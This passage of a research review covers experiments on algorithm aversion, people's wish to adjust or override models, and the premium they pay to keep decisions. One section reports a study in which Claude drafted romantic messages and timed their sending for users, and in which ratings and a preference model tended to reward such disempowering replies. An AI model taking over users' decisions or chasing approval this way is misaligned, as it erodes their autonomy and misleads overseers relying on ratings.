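One interpretation is that control helps people become comfortable enough with a model that they no longer need the control. The people who could adjust the model also had more confidence in it relative to themselves and rated its accuracy higher relative to their own. If this continued over many rounds, adjustability would be a temporary stage before full automation. A company could offer control to attract hesitant customers, then withdraw the control once they had stopped using it.

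But the comparison has a flaw, which the researchers acknowledge in a footnote. People who used the unchanged model in the first round made no forecasts of their own, so they never found out how badly they would have done. That alone could have left them with a higher opinion of their own judgement. They may also have wanted to try the adjustable version because it was new to them.

The table also gives little support to the idea that early control stops people from abandoning an algorithm, since about the same share of each group went back to relying on themselves. Control in the first round seems instead to have led more people to choose the model alone rather than the adjustable version. Whatever they had done before, most people may have stayed with the model simply because they could now adjust it.

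After ten forecasts and feedback on their errors, about half of those who'd had control chose to keep it. This is some evidence that the effect lasts, especially since the 2015 participants often abandoned a model after seeing it make mistakes. But participants made this choice only once, a few minutes later, and no experiment in the paper followed people long enough to show whether the 30% would keep growing.

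### Control for its own sake or a way to avoid commitment

The article *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'*, from Knowledge at Wharton, describes control as the central issue. That could mean that people enjoy being in charge of a machine, or simply that they dislike promising in advance to follow a forecaster who is sure to make mistakes.

Another experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, Study S5, helps to separate these ideas. They offered 2,014 people forecasts from either the model or a previous participant who was not an expert. Participants knew that both sets of forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some people had to accept the forecasts unchanged, while others could move them by up to five percentiles. The right to adjust raised acceptance of the model's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and of the other person's from 21% to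 41%. In both cases it multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 2.6.

People were as keen to have some say over a fellow participant's forecasts as over an algorithm's, so the wish to adjust is not specific to machines. That makes it more likely to last, because it does not depend on a distrust of AI that could fade with familiarity. But it is also not a demand for human judgement as such. A customer who wants to be able to change a tax return prepared by an AI would probably want the same right over one prepared by an accountant.

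Study S5 cannot show why people want that right. If they wanted it to correct mistakes, they should have valued a limit of 10 percentiles much more than a limit of 2, and in Study 2 they did not. They also adjusted forecasts less than they could have. People with the 10-percentile limit moved forecasts by 5 percentiles on average, so we would expect those with a limit of 2 to use nearly all of it, but they used only two thirds. That people did not value the larger limit much more also casts some doubt on the idea that they enjoy control for its own sake, since moving a forecast from 60 to 58 gives them little control.

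A dislike of all-or-nothing commitments fits better. Suppose the model would put a student at the 60th percentile and a participant would put the same student at the 40th. A participant who accepts the fixed model must give up their own estimate completely, and one who refuses it never learns the model's estimate. Either choice discards information that might be useful. A two-percentile adjustment hardly solves this problem, but it may make participants feel less like they are giving up their own view when they accept the model.

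The wording of the experiment may have strengthened that feeling. Before choosing, participants with the fixed model had to type out a sentence saying that they would "not be able to change the model's estimates". They then decided whether to use "only" the model's estimates, while the option to use an adjustable model did not include the word "only". Some of the gap between the groups could come from this emphasis on what people were giving up, which few products share. Bohlen and colleagues also had participants type a summary of their condition, so their replication does not settle whether the wording mattered.

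The effect was also much smaller when people did not have to give up their own judgement to use the algorithm. In the experiment by Sele and Chugunova, where the alternative was another person's recommendation, participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time even when they could not adjust either recommendation. Letting them adjust either one raised this by only 7 percentage points. The increase hints that control matters slightly more with algorithms than with people, contrary to Study S5. But the reported significance test seems to treat each participant's four choices as independent, which would overstate how certain the result is.

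Schaap and Bosse tested the wish for a final say more directly. Participants rated their preference between a human expert and an algorithm on a seven-point scale. Each adviser either gave them the final say or did not, and offered either a high or a low benefit. In one experiment, 210 people had £1 of real money to invest, with an expected profit of 3% or 21%. The higher profit shifted preferences by about two points towards whoever offered it, while the final say had no significant effect. For an imagined dating service, however, giving users the final say over the algorithm's choice of partner shifted preferences towards the algorithm by 1.7 points, compared with 1.3 points for raising the accuracy of its matches from 75% to 95%.

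The investment result is hard to reconcile with a strong general taste for control. Participants were betting on share prices over one minute, and few of them could have had a good reason to overrule the adviser. In dating, the final say is useful because people know things about their own romantic tastes that a dating service does not. The dating result also fits the view that people value agency for its own sake in personal matters, and the experiment provides no way to separate the two explanations. Both suggest that sellers will find more demand for control in choices about a partner, a home or a holiday than in forecasts of share prices.

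In their 2023 paper *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Cheng and Chouldechova tested process control, which gives people a say in how the algorithm works. They let some participants choose which training algorithm would produce the model, and let others choose which facts about each case it would use. Choosing the training algorithm made people more willing to use the model, but choosing the facts did not.

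The first result is hard to explain as a wish to correct mistakes, because someone who chooses a training algorithm still cannot change a forecast that looks wrong. Participants may have believed that their choice would give them a better model, or they may have felt more responsible for it. The second result shows that not every kind of involvement is enough. Inputs might seem more natural to ask users about, since a person may have views on whether a student's favourite subject matters but none on which of two statistical methods is better.

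Giving people both process and outcome control reduced aversion no more than giving them either one alone. Similarly, raising the limit on adjustments from 2 to 10 percentiles did not detectably increase use. A company that already lets users edit an AI's output may therefore win few extra users by also letting them choose the model behind it. None of these experiments put a price on either kind of control. In the 2018 studies, choosing an adjustable model generally raised people's earnings, so the results don't show how much pay they would have given up for that control.

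## When people prefer the algorithm's advice to a person's

People who are free to ignore an algorithm's advice often trust it more than a person's. Logg and colleagues gave participants identical numbers as advice, telling some that the numbers came from an algorithm and others that they came from people. The advice had more influence on participants who were told it came from an algorithm, an effect the researchers called algorithm appreciation.

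They measured it by the weight of advice, as Berger and colleagues later did in their call-centre experiment:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 183 pounds, is advised that he weighs 163, and settles on 174. The weight they gave the advice is (174 − 183) ÷ (163 − 183) = 45%. When the adviser is one randomly chosen person, the best weight to give the advice is generally 50%, but in earlier research people typically moved only 30% to 35% of the way toward it.

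### The experiments

Logg and colleagues ran six experiments, five of which compared the weight people gave to advice from an algorithm and from a person. The table shows the first four of these comparisons, and its last row shows another they added later.

| Experiment | Participants | What they estimated | Supposed human source | Weight: algorithm / human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 202 | A person's weight from a photograph | Average of past participants | 45% / 30% |
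| 1B | 215 | Songs' positions in next week's chart | 275 other participants | 37% / 21% |
| 1C | 286 | How much someone would like a possible date | 48 people | 38% / 26% |
| 2 | 102 of 154 | Weight, same photograph | One other participant | 50% / 35% |
| Added later | 671 | A visual estimate | One of 314 past participants | 34% / 24% |

The remaining 52 people in Experiment 2 could choose whose advice to see, and 39 of them (75%) chose the algorithm. Experts had not expected results like these. Before seeing the results of the dating experiment, 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list for specialists in judgement and decision-making, predicted on average that people would give human advice 14 percentage points more weight than the algorithm's, but people gave it about 11 points less. Some companies also seem to expect people to prefer human advice. Stitch Fix, a clothing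 service that combines algorithms with human stylists, puts a personal note from a stylist in each box.

Experiment 3 reused the airline-passenger task from the 2015 studies. Before anyone had made a forecast, the 403 participants chose whose forecast would determine their bonus. In the group choosing between the algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% in the group choosing between the algorithm and themselves. Confidence in the algorithm was almost the same in both groups, but participants had more confidence in themselves than in a fellow participant.

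Experiment 4 compared 301 online workers with 70 national security professionals, who made forecasts for their jobs more often. Everyone estimated the weight of the person in the photograph and made three forecasts, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The online workers gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, and were less accurate than the online workers when the advice came from the algorithm. The evidence about accuracy is modest because it rests on three forecasts, and the advice for one was badly wrong. But the experiment suggests that professionals, who are often the intended users of expensive software, may be the hardest to persuade.

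### How appreciation and aversion can both hold

The participants in these experiments never saw the algorithm make a mistake. People in the 2015 studies and in Berger and colleagues' experiment were also more willing to use an algorithm before they saw its errors. Algorithm appreciation may therefore be mostly a first impression. That impression can last a long time if nobody finds out how good the advice was, as with a forecast of the climate in 2050 or advice on which of two job applicants to hire.

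People who take advice keep the final say. A participant who moves 45% of the way towards an algorithm's estimate has used the algorithm but given more weight to their own opinion. In the terms of the 2018 experiments, this is a modifiable algorithm with no limit on changes, so a person can appreciate algorithms and still want control over them. Having to delegate completely does not always produce aversion, though. In Experiment 3, 66% preferred the algorithm to themselves even though they had to accept its forecast unchanged. In the 2018 student forecasting task, where participants knew the size of the model's average error, only 32% to 47% accepted an algorithm they couldn't change. The tasks differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but knowing that an algorithm is imperfect may make people less willing to commit to it.

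Whether people prefer an algorithm's advice also depends on whose advice it is compared with, so someone can consistently prefer an algorithm to a stranger and a doctor to an algorithm. The fall from 88% to 66% suggests that some apparent aversion to algorithms is a preference for one's own opinion. Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm's advice with that of ordinary participants. The meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues found a small average aversion to AI overall, but the average was −0.27 standard deviations when studies compared AI with a human expert and 0.01 when they compared it with a non-expert.

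Finally, people can prefer an algorithm to a person and still use it too little. In the experiment that Logg and colleagues added later, participants knew that the algorithm drew on the estimates of 314 people and that the human adviser was one of those people. For the greatest accuracy, they should have given the algorithm a weight of about 100% and the person about 50%. They gave the algorithm 34% and the person 24%, so they relied more on the algorithm but fell further short of the best weight for it.

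### Tasks that seem to need a human

Two papers from 2019 showed that people's willingness to rely on algorithms depends on the task. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found that consumers relied on algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni and colleagues attributed patients' reluctance to use medical AI to their belief that it would neglect what was unique about them.

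Later evidence supports the idea of uniqueness better than that of subjectivity. Logg and colleagues had already found appreciation in a task as subjective as romantic attraction, although participants were predicting a stranger's taste and had no stake in the match. Zehnle and colleagues found average aversion of 0.26 standard deviations for subjective tasks and 0.19 for objective ones, but the difference was not significant.

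*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to reconcile the findings. It is a meta-analysis of 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Coders rated 93 kinds of decision on whether AI seemed more capable than people and whether the decision needed to be tailored to the individual. When AI seemed more capable and tailoring seemed unnecessary, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations. In all other cases, they preferred humans by an average of 0.50 standard deviations.

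Suppose we pick at random one person's rating of an AI and another person's rating of a human. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.27 means that the AI gets the higher rating about 58% of the time, and an effect of −0.50 means that the human does about 64% of the time.

The supplement by Qin and colleagues gives results for each combination of capability and tailoring. The figures below exclude eight outliers, and positive numbers mean that people preferred AI.

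| | Little need for tailoring | Strong need for tailoring |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable than people | +0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable than people | −0.47 | −0.36 |

Believing that AI is better at a task is associated with a shift of 0.74 standard deviations in AI's favour when the task needs little tailoring, but makes no visible difference when it needs a lot. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) says people are happy to leave work such as fraud detection and sorting large datasets to AI, but want a person for work such as therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. Improvements in AI should therefore persuade people to accept automated fraud detection sooner than automated therapy.

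Emotion seems to matter less than whether the advice is tailored to the person. Among decisions where AI seemed more capable, people were no more averse to it when strong emotions were involved. This is further evidence that people object to advisers that treat them like everyone else.

But the table compares different tasks, and nobody followed a single task while AI became better at it. Only 27 effect sizes cover the combination of high capability and high need for tailoring, the fewest of any combination. The capability ratings are also coders' judgments of how capable AI seemed. If the coders thought AI was bad at therapy for the same reasons that participants disliked the idea, their ratings would partly reflect the preference they were supposed to explain.

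### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, 236 military cadets and 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, from nine countries, had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That rate alone doesn't show strong aversion to AI, because it needs to be compared with how often participants rejected correct advice from the human analyst.

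The 45% is a share of trials, and it probably counts many in which there was nothing to reject. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine randomly assigned versions of a round involved AI advice. That would give about 1,560 rounds with AI advice for the public and 524 for the cadets. *What is Human in Judgment?* bases its percentages on 1,592 and 516 trials, so they appear to cover every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the advice was wrong or agreed with the person's first answer. Since about half of the advice was right, the rate of "rejecting correct advice" could hardly have exceeded 50%. A rate of 45% mostly means that people seldom changed their answers, some of which were already right.

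Comparing AI advice with human advice avoids this problem. Neither group was significantly more or less likely to change an answer for an AI than for a human analyst, so there is no sign of aversion to AI as such. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they read that the adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing. The public sample hardly reacted to that information. The cadets were also less likely to switch to match wrong AI advice, with an estimated chance of 8%, compared with 18% for the public, after adjustment for other differences.

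The researchers think military education may explain the cadets' better judgement. But the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so the cadets also had three more years to get used to AI. Either way, people who know more about AI seem to care less about whether an adviser is a machine and more about how well it works. A company selling to such people might do better to publish test results than to add an override button.

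### Chat assistants and what users reward

Chat assistants give users full outcome control, since they can edit or ignore any sentence or ask for another answer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how people use that control in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain both worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. An AI model classified the conversations so that the researchers did not have to read them.

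They looked for conversations that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their moral judgements with the AI's, or taking over decisions and actions that ought to express their own values. In one pattern of the third kind, Claude wrote complete romantic messages, including the emojis, and told users how many hours to wait before sending them. Users appeared to send the messages with little or no change and came back for the next instruction.

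Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

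These results are surprising given the meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues, because people deferred to AI most in the areas where experiments find that they prefer a human. One reason may be that the experiments offer a choice between an AI and a doctor or therapist, while a person using a chatbot may have nobody else to ask. In conversations that showed moderate or severe dependence on Claude, about a quarter of users seemed to have no working support from other people. Another reason may be that an assistant seems to treat someone as an individual after reading 100 messages about their marriage.

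Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a larger share of thumbs up than average. When there were signs that harm had actually happened, ratings differed by kind. Users gave below-average ratings when they had acted on the AI's words or adopted its moral judgements and showed signs of regret, as with people who sent a message it had drafted and then said "it wasn't me". But users who had come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they did not know it was false.

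A company that trained its assistant to maximise such ratings would therefore have a reason to make it take decisions away from users. Suppose someone asks whether to leave their partner. An assistant that replies "you must leave" and drafts the message may earn a thumbs up that evening, while one that asks what the person wants from the relationship may seem unhelpful. If the person regrets sending the message a week later, they may never change the rating, so the company will still count the conversation as a success.

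Ratings are weak evidence of what people would choose if they saw both replies. Users rated whole conversations, and only some users gave ratings. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a reply that left the decision to them. The difference could also reflect the kind of person who asks such questions, although the pattern was similar across subjects.

The researchers tested the training incentive more directly with a preference model, a program companies use to train assistants by predicting which replies people would prefer. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering replies, generated up to 32 replies to each, and selected the one the preference model scored highest. Choosing from more replies favours high-scoring replies more strongly, but it did not change the share of disempowering replies very much. Anthropic had trained this preference model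 to score replies for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. Training on people's ratings alone might encourage disempowering replies more, though a company can offset that effect. This preference model did not do much to discourage such replies either.

The results also complicate the idea that people will keep control of AI if the market offers them that control. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they have to compete with independent AI agents. If the humans in those teams mostly pass on what the AI writes, the teams could win business while their work expresses fewer and fewer human values, even though customers would still see a person in charge.

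### Whether aversion is shrinking

Zehnle and colleagues sorted their results by period and by what each study measured. Negative numbers mean that people responded less favorably to AI than to humans.

| What the study measured | 2015–2019 | 2020 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | −0.42 | −0.12 |
| Judgements, such as of competence | −0.31 | 0.02 |
| Feelings | −0.60 | −0.17 |
| Behaviour | −0.32 | −0.19 |

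By the 2020s, participants no longer rated AI as less competent than humans, but they still avoided it slightly. Behaviour, which decides whether a product sells, also changed less than opinions or feelings did. The trend comes from comparing different studies, so part of it could reflect a change in the tasks that researchers chose. The studies also stop in 2023, and those in the meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues stop in 2022, so almost none of them could have tested assistants like those people use now.

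Aversion has probably shrunk most for impersonal work in which AI has a clear advantage. The average was −0.12 in operations and management and −0.11 when studies presented the AI as better than the human; neither differs significantly from zero. Aversion was much stronger in law and public safety (−0.45) and in social welfare (−0.40), where a decision can take away someone's freedom or income. In experiments, people still say they want a human for health and relationships, but the share of rated Claude conversations with potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, including within the personal subjects where it was already most common. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether people had become more willing to defer or different people had started leaving ratings.

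The aversion that remains may be largely an objection to AI that acts by itself. Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded worse to AI than to humans by 0.28 standard deviations when the AI had extensive autonomy, and by an insignificant 0.05 when its autonomy was limited. According to *Not all AI is created equal*, an article from Esade, the business school of one of the researchers, trust rises considerably when people feel that they can override the AI or opt out. This should help companies that sell adjustable AI, but they may not need to offer much control, because Claude's users could already override everything it wrote and those who relied on it most heavily rarely did so.

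## What people will pay to keep a decision: laboratory measurements

People may refuse to hand over a decision because they like making it, or because they expect to make it better than anyone else would. An investor who turns down a fund manager because she expects to beat him doesn't think she is giving anything up, and she may change her mind once she sees her results. An investor who expects to do worse than the manager and still keeps the decision is paying a control premium. Economists separate a taste for control from overconfidence by asking people how well they expect to do before offering them the choice.

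### Betting on oneself

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, used a quiz to measure how much people will give up to keep control. Participants chose between winning money if they answered a question correctly and winning it if a partner answered a different question correctly. They bet on themselves in 64.9% of the choices. Based on their own estimates of the odds, they would have done so in 56.4% if they had cared only about money. On average, they were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to have the money depend on their own answers.

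According to the 2012 draft by Owens and colleagues, 86 people in the main conditions, mostly students at the University of Delaware, saw each of their own ten questions and their partner's ten for 15 seconds. After each question, they estimated the chance of a correct answer. To encourage honest estimates, a computer drew a random probability, and anyone whose estimate was no higher than the draw got a lottery with that chance of winning instead of a bet on the question. People who exaggerated their chances could therefore miss a better bet. Participants learned only afterwards that they would choose between pairs of bets, each worth $20, with only their own estimates on the screen.

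The premium is the dollar value of the lead a partner needs before a participant bets on the partner instead of themselves. For example, a participant might bet on themselves when the chances are equal and on the partner when the partner's chance is 20 percentage points higher. They switch somewhere between 0 and 20 points, and the midpoint, 10% of a $20 prize, gives a premium of $2. A stricter rule counts only the better bets a participant turned down, which gives $0 here. The average premium was $1.19 under the first rule and $0.62 under the stricter one, or 15% and 8% of the roughly $8 that a bet earned on average.

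Premiums varied widely between people. Under the stricter rule, 45 of the 69 participants who chose consistently had no premium, 18 would have paid an average of $3.02 to bet on themselves, and six would have paid to avoid doing so. Even people who would not pay for control tended to take it when it was free. Of the 26 in the no-premium group who faced a tie, 19 bet on themselves every time.

Participants' preference for betting on themselves also weakened as the gap between the two chances of winning grew. When the chances were within 10 percentage points of each other, participants bet on themselves in 65.8% of choices, although their estimates favored doing so in only 53.8%. When the gap exceeded 20 points, they almost always took the better bet.

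The size of the overall effect is less certain than the published abstract suggests. In the draft, participants who had estimated their chances bet on themselves in 59.9% of choices, while their estimates justified doing so in 56.3%. The draft also reports the 64.9% figure, but for 22 other people who looked at the questions and chose without estimating their chances. If the published figure comes from that group, the gap of 8.5 points compares some people's choices with other people's beliefs. Owens and colleagues think that seeing the odds on the screen discourages people from paying for control, and that the smaller gap is therefore an underestimate. But people who never wrote down odds may also have judged their chances differently.

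Another possible explanation is that people know more about their own minds than about a stranger's, and may bet on themselves to avoid the unknown. The experimenters therefore told one group how confident the partner was, how well the partner had done on an earlier quiz and how many people had previously answered the question correctly. This information did not lower the average premium per person, but across all choices people's excess bets on themselves almost disappeared.

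### Pricing the right to decide

The quiz partner answered questions but made no decisions for anyone. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) measured how much people value the right to decide itself. A "principal" could keep control of a project or hand it to an "agent". Whoever had control picked one of two versions of the project and chose its chance of success, with higher chances costing more. Before learning what the agent intended to choose, the principal stated the lowest chance of success at which they would hand over control.

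In one version of the game, a principal who kept the project and paid for a 60% chance of success could expect 136 points after costs. The principal could also expect 136 points by handing the project to an agent who chose a 40% chance, because the agent would bear the cost. A principal interested only in average earnings should therefore have required a minimum chance of 40% from the agent. One who required 60% would give up a project worth 136 points only for an expected 154, and so valued the right to decide at 18 points.

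That calculation ignores risk, and a cautious principal may have preferred one of the two gambles because it was safer. Later in the session, Bartling and colleagues showed the principals both gambles again, without saying where they came from, and asked what guaranteed payment they would accept in place of each. If the right to decide had no value of its own, the two answers should have matched. Instead, principals valued the gamble they had demanded from the agent 16.7% more, on average, than the one they would have had by keeping control. Of the 69 principals, 83% put a positive value on the right to decide. The size of the premium depends heavily on how one allows for risk, though, since the difference in average points was only 7.1%.

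Principals valued the right to decide more when their interests matched the agent's than when they clashed strongly. This is hard to explain by a wish for power over an opponent or a fear of being exploited. In 2020, Ferreira and colleagues, who also studied decision rights, traced the motive to self-reliance. People who want to rely on themselves could be as reluctant to depend on a machine as on another person.

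Participants in these experiments may not have noticed how much they were giving up. *The Intrinsic Value of Control* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2016) made the sacrifice easier to see. Its 26 participants picked one of two shapes, and a correct pick paid £10. The outcomes were random, so a pick was right half the time and worth £5 on average. Participants could instead let an adviser pick for them, after seeing the adviser's success rate and fee. Delegating to an adviser who was right 75% of the time and charged nothing was worth £7.50 on average. The average participant was indifferent between picking and delegating only when delegating was worth £7.53.

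Overconfidence does not explain this, because participants estimated their own success rate at 49.9%. They turned down 42% of the offers they should have accepted but accepted only 3% of those they should have turned down. They were just as reluctant to accept offers when a wrong pick lost money, and a second experiment with 25 people found the same pattern. The researchers report that participants knew they were choosing badly in financial terms.

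The £2.53 is the most that the average participant would give up. Participants actually earned only about £0.55 less per choice than they could have, since many offers were either too low to tempt them or high enough that they accepted. The researchers had also led participants to believe that hidden rules determined the winning shapes, so anyone who still hoped they had worked out the rules had a reason to keep picking that was unrelated to control.

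### People who would rather not choose

Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, looked for both people who would pay to keep a decision and people who would pay to give one up. Each participant first chose repeatedly between two gambles while a computer adjusted one of the prizes, until the participant liked both gambles equally. The researchers then measured how much the participant would pay to choose between those two gambles rather than let another participant choose. Participants who like both gambles equally can't get a better one by choosing, so whatever they pay is for making the choice themselves.

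Of the 1,422 people in the online sample, 54% would pay to choose, and they offered an average of 14% of what the gamble was worth. Another 27% would pay to have someone else choose, and offered an average of 9%. The remaining 19% would not pay for either. The average over everyone was 5% in favour of choosing, but the median was less than 1%, because a sizeable group would have paid much more than the typical person.

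Standard psychological questionnaires, including one on the desire for control, did not predict who would pay to keep a decision. A company probably can't find these customers by asking people how much they like to be in charge.

In a smaller follow-up with 195 people, a coin toss replaced the other participant, and the average price fell by half. People therefore seem to pay partly to keep another person from deciding for them. An AI is impersonal like the coin but weighs the options like a person, so we can't tell from this result which price would apply to it. Freundt and colleagues also cannot rule out that some participants saw an unknown person's choice as random and paid because they disliked leaving the outcome to chance.

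People also give up decisions to avoid the effort of making them. In *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control*, Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2025) gave participants 18 investment problems with $2 to invest in each. Participants could pay $0.25 to have their own choice count or accept, for free, the choice of a fellow participant called Pat, whose choices they knew to be typical. Some had already solved the same problems, and the computer reused their old answers if they kept control. They let Pat decide 31% of the time. Others were seeing the problems for the first time and had to work out an answer if they kept control. They let Pat decide 55% of the time.

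Experience reduced this difference but did not remove it. People who had already solved the problems but had to select an option again gave up 46% of their decisions. The $0.25 fee does not isolate the control premium, because participants may have preferred their own investment to Pat's. But the experiment shows that people value control less when using it takes work. Users of a navigation app might therefore pay for a setting that avoids motorways, which they choose once, but not for having to approve every turn.

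### When the alternative is an AI

All these prices are for keeping a decision from being made by another person or a coin toss. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments with real payments, one about hiring and the other about forecasting, that measured how willing each participant was to delegate to an AI and, separately, to a human. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. If distrust of machines were the main obstacle, they should have been more willing to delegate to the human. The researchers suggest that much of what looks like algorithm aversion is a general wish to make one's own decisions.

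An earlier experiment by the same economists, *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, measured that wish in money by offering people a range of extra payments for letting an algorithm decide. Someone who would accept an extra €1 but not an extra €0.50 values keeping the decision at between €0.50 and €1. That amount can also reflect doubts about the algorithm. Information about how well it had performed made people more willing to rely on it, at least for some of the payments.

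In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) found in two experiments with 5,639 people that participants delegated even moral decisions more often to an AI than to a human, the opposite of what surveys would suggest.

The algorithm's goal also matters. *Trust in interactions with AI systems* summarises an experiment on choices between lotteries in which most people were initially willing to delegate to an algorithm that maximised the average payoff. Noticeably fewer delegated to one designed to imitate their own choices. People were also more likely to abandon this personalised algorithm after it won them nothing, but not the payoff-maximising one. Imitating a customer's tastes may therefore be a poor substitute for letting the customer decide.

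These results are mixed news for a company selling AI. People's reluctance to give up their own decisions may last because, like the wish to adjust forecasts in the 2018 experiments, it is not specific to machines. But it doesn't protect other people's jobs. A customer who eventually delegates a decision may prefer the software to the company's human adviser.

### Advisers and delegates in a negotiation

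In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave people different amounts of control over the same AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 243 participants formed 81 groups of three and traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help. An adviser suggested moves that the player could edit or ignore. A coach commented on moves the player had drafted. A delegate moved for the player, who chose each turn whether to use it but could not change or veto its move.

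Groups in an earlier experiment without AI achieved 53.7% of the greatest possible gains from trade. The table shows how much each kind of help added to that figure and which kind participants said they would want if they played again.

| Kind of help | Would choose it for another game | Change in the group's gains (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.6 |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 |
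| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 |
| None | 21% | – |

Delegates had the highest estimated gains, but the evidence is only suggestive. The result was significant on its own (p = 0.03) but not after correcting for the testing of three kinds of help (p = 0.10).

Zhu and colleagues blame a "human filter" for the poor results of the adviser and the coach. In adviser games, players asked for help with only 55% of their offers and changed 29% of the adviser's suggested offers, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Coached players revised their offer only 30.5% of the time.

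The details of the trades fit this explanation less well. Accepted trades that began with AI help were about as valuable in adviser games as in delegate games (3.20 and 3.29 in joint gains) and about as numerous (158 and 160). Trades that people proposed by hand differed more, and were worth 2.68 in adviser games and 3.11 in delegate games. Perhaps the delegates' bolder offers improved everyone's trading, or perhaps the better negotiators chose to play by hand when the alternative was a delegate. The AI also took more than ten seconds of each 60-second turn, which left players with an adviser or coach less time to think.

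The 44% also doesn't show that so many people would pay for control, because the survey question had no price attached. The researchers had deliberately not told participants how good the AI was, so someone who didn't know that delegates earned more could prefer the adviser without meaning to give anything up.

### How large a lead the premium can withstand

A control premium implies a point at which people hand over the decision anyway. Let *h* be what a person's own decisions earn and *a* what the alternative earns. Someone willing to give up at most a share *s* of the alternative's earnings keeps control as long as

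*h* ≥ (1 − *s*) × *a*, which is the same as *a* ÷ *h* ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − *s*).

Owens and colleagues report an average premium of 8% to 15%, which means people keep control until the alternative earns about 1.09 to 1.18 times as much. The table applies the same formula to the other average premiums.

| Experiment | Alternative to deciding oneself | Share given up (*s*) | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
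| Freundt and colleagues | Coin toss | 2% | 1.02 |
| Freundt and colleagues | Another participant | 5% | 1.05 |
| Owens and colleagues | Bet on a partner | 8–15% | 1.09–1.18 |
| Bartling and colleagues | Agent | 14% | 1.17 |
| Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues | Adviser | 34% | 1.51 |

In the negotiation experiment, groups with delegates earned an estimated 1.14 times as much as groups with advisers. This difference is small enough that someone who would pay a 13% premium to keep the decision could knowingly choose the adviser.

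In the first student forecasting task of 2015, the model's bonuses were 1.29 times the participants' own. A person who knew this and still turned down the model would be giving up more than 22% of the available earnings, which is more than most of the averages in the table. But the participants did not know this, and those who had seen both forecasters expected the model to earn only about 1.16 times as much as they would. Given those beliefs, a willingness to give up 14% of expected earnings would be enough to justify keeping the decision.

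This comparison is only an illustration. It combines different people and tasks, and a desire for control cannot explain why people also dropped the model in favour of a stranger. Still, it shows how a modest premium and a mistaken belief can together keep people from using a much better algorithm. Correcting the belief alone could make many of them switch.

Higher stakes do not seem to weaken the premium. When Bartling and colleagues doubled all the payoffs, the value of the right to decide roughly doubled too. Freundt and colleagues repeated their test with students in a laboratory, where each point was worth several times more money than online, and the students offered a broadly similar number of points. People therefore seem to give up a percentage of what is at stake rather than a fixed sum. But the sums in both experiments were small, a few Swiss francs at most, so we cannot tell from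 them whether someone would give up 10% of a pension to manage it personally.

If a person's decisions earn 100 and an AI's earn 110, keeping control costs 9% of the AI's earnings, and it still costs 9% if the figures are 100,000 and 110,000. But if the person still earns 100 and the AI improves until it earns 130, the cost rises to 23%, and at 200 it reaches 50%. If the AI's lead keeps growing, the cost of keeping control will eventually exceed any fixed percentage that people are willing to pay.

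Demand would fall gradually, because premiums differ so much between people. The 18 quiz participants with a positive premium under the stricter rule would have given up $3.02 on average, or nearly 38% of what a bet typically earned. That corresponds to a break-even ratio of about 1.6. A seller could keep serving people like them long after most customers had stopped paying to keep the decision.

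Sellers can also offer partial control. The prices in the table are for keeping a whole decision, but in the 2018 experiments many people accepted a model once they could change its forecasts slightly. None of the experiments here measured what people would pay for such a small right. Customers may value it less than keeping the whole decision, but it also reduces performance far less, so they might still want it when the AI's performance lead is large enough to end demand for full control.

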